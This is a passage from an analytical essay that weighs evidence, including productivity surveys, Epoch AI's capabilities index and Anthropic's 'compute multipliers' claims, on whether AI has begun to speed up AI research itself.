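Anthropic's own estimate is much lower than its figures for code might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August risk report the company called its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it otherwise would. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The gain shrinks steadily as the measure gets closer to actual progress:

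| Measure | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic research staff's estimates of their own output with AI, March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of Anthropic's research because of AI, August 2026 | Less than twice |

The METR survey covers a different group of people, so its place in the table is only suggestive. Still, the first and last figures are easy to reconcile. If writing code took half of all research time and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would become

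$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity anyway, since it counts lines and not their value.

The fourfold figure comes from a poll in which 130 employees estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. That restriction should exclude optional extras like the 800 fixes, but Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. People who watch an agent finish a day's work in an hour may forget the time they spent explaining the task and checking the result.

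Epoch AI's capabilities index offers a test from outside the companies. If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, the top score should rise faster each year. That score was about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was slightly higher, at about 16 points a year, but one unusually strong model could explain the difference.

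Epoch AI finds that the index sped up once, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024. Automated research is an unlikely cause, because AI did very little of Anthropic's coding at the time and Claude Code came out ten months later. The arrival of reasoning models is a better explanation.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interprets the index more dramatically, arguing that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made as much progress in two months as would normally take at least half a year. It asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. At 14 points a year, half a year's progress is about seven points, so if the pace had lasted, the leading score would have risen by another seven points every two months. Instead, it was close to the old trend line in September, so the jump looks more like a temporary boost.

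The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar view from the laboratories' own charts. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This reading and OpenAI's report of rising success rates could both be true, because success on the tasks that researchers choose to delegate can rise while performance on a fixed set of research problems stays the same. Naam's reading is a useful corrective to charts of code and spending, but a few months of flat results can't rule out a later rise.

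The capabilities index has a weakness of its own as a test, because it responds to everything that makes models better, including more chips. With the 6.5 points that Cunningham and colleagues use for each *e*-fold increase, and yearly growth factors of $g_T$ for training compute and $g_A$ for algorithmic efficiency, the index should rise each year by roughly

$$6.5\,(\ln g_T + \ln g_A)$$

If training compute grows fivefold a year, chips and longer training account for about 10.5 points of the index's observed rise of 14 points a year. The remaining 3.5 points correspond to algorithms improving about 1.7-fold a year. This is lower than most direct estimates, perhaps because training compute has grown more slowly of late. The calculation is rough, but it shows how little the index responds to faster algorithmic progress, which is the part AI researchers are most likely to influence. If AI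 doubled the pace of that progress, the index would rise by 17.5 points a year instead of 14, an increase of only 25%.

### The case that acceleration has begun

The best case on the other side starts from that insensitivity. OpenAI's agents overtook its human staff in hours worked only in June 2026. If the pace of algorithmic progress had doubled that month, the leading score in September would have been less than one point higher, even if every discovery had gone into a finished model at once. A steady index is therefore strong evidence against a large acceleration in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence for or against one that began in the summer of 2026.

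Most research also consists of work that AI already does well. Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, a person who only sets directions can steer far more of this work than one who also carries it out. Anthropic thinks the acceleration would compound even in this conservative case.

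The first part of the argument is persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else without using any human time. Each researcher could then direct up to 20 times as much work. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once. For further gains, Claude would have to set directions as well, or new methods would have to keep making each hour of directed work more productive. The extra work would also need chips to run on.

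OpenAI's summer restrictions show how tight the supply of chips is. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company limited where the model could run. In the following week, the computing given to reinforcement learning and related experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing given to the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to use the freed chips. That is what one would expect if computing, rather than ideas or labour, limits the pace of research, but one week at one company is weak evidence for such a general claim.

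Anthropic now claims that AI could relieve this shortage by getting more work out of each chip. In November 2026, as the company began presenting itself to investors ahead of selling shares to the public, its co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", the company's name for gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to a transcript Willison published, Brown said that multipliers build on each other, and that Claude will be able to discover them entirely by itself, so their number will grow faster and faster. Anthropic has also described it as a core conviction that its improvements "are compounding over time".

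This is the closest any statement from the laboratories has come to the old proposal that learning networks could replace better chips as the source of growth in computing power. Brown also gave an example of AI getting work out of hardware. Moving Claude to a new family of chips had previously taken dozens of engineers months. In 2026, Mythos got it running on AMD's graphics processors in three days, and wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels with almost no human help.

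The AMD example shows an impressive saving in labour, and it gives Anthropic access to chips it couldn't easily use before. But someone had to make those chips first, and Brown didn't say how close the new kernels came to the chips' peak throughput. For the multipliers to compound, they would have to stack, and each would also have to make the next one quicker to find with the same staff and chips. Gains that people find stack too, though Gundlach and colleagues found that they partly overlap. Brown gave no figures on how often Anthropic finds multipliers or what each one costs, and he described Claude's independent discoveries as still to come. He also wanted his audience to buy shares.

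Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest statement in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Unlike Brown, he was arguing for regulation and a slower pace. His statement is well supported by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures if it means that AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI. If it means that each generation speeds up the next by more than the last one did, it goes beyond anything Anthropic has published. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still below their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, although they thought it was getting stronger.

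In a point that favours Amodei, METR criticises the argument in Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates it completely. The absence of any AL5 work is therefore weak reassurance. A laboratory where people still approve every step could speed up severalfold if each approval covered more work. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows at what stage the frictions that normally slow such growth will take hold.

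An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI could become very good at tasks whose results are quick to check, use that skill to reduce the computing needed for training, and still improve slowly at everything else. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate well before most benchmark scores did, and an index that averages over many kinds of task would be slow to show it. The laboratories could detect it sooner by tracking how much less computing they need each quarter to train a model of fixed ability, along with the staff and chips they used to find the savings, but none of them publishes these figures.
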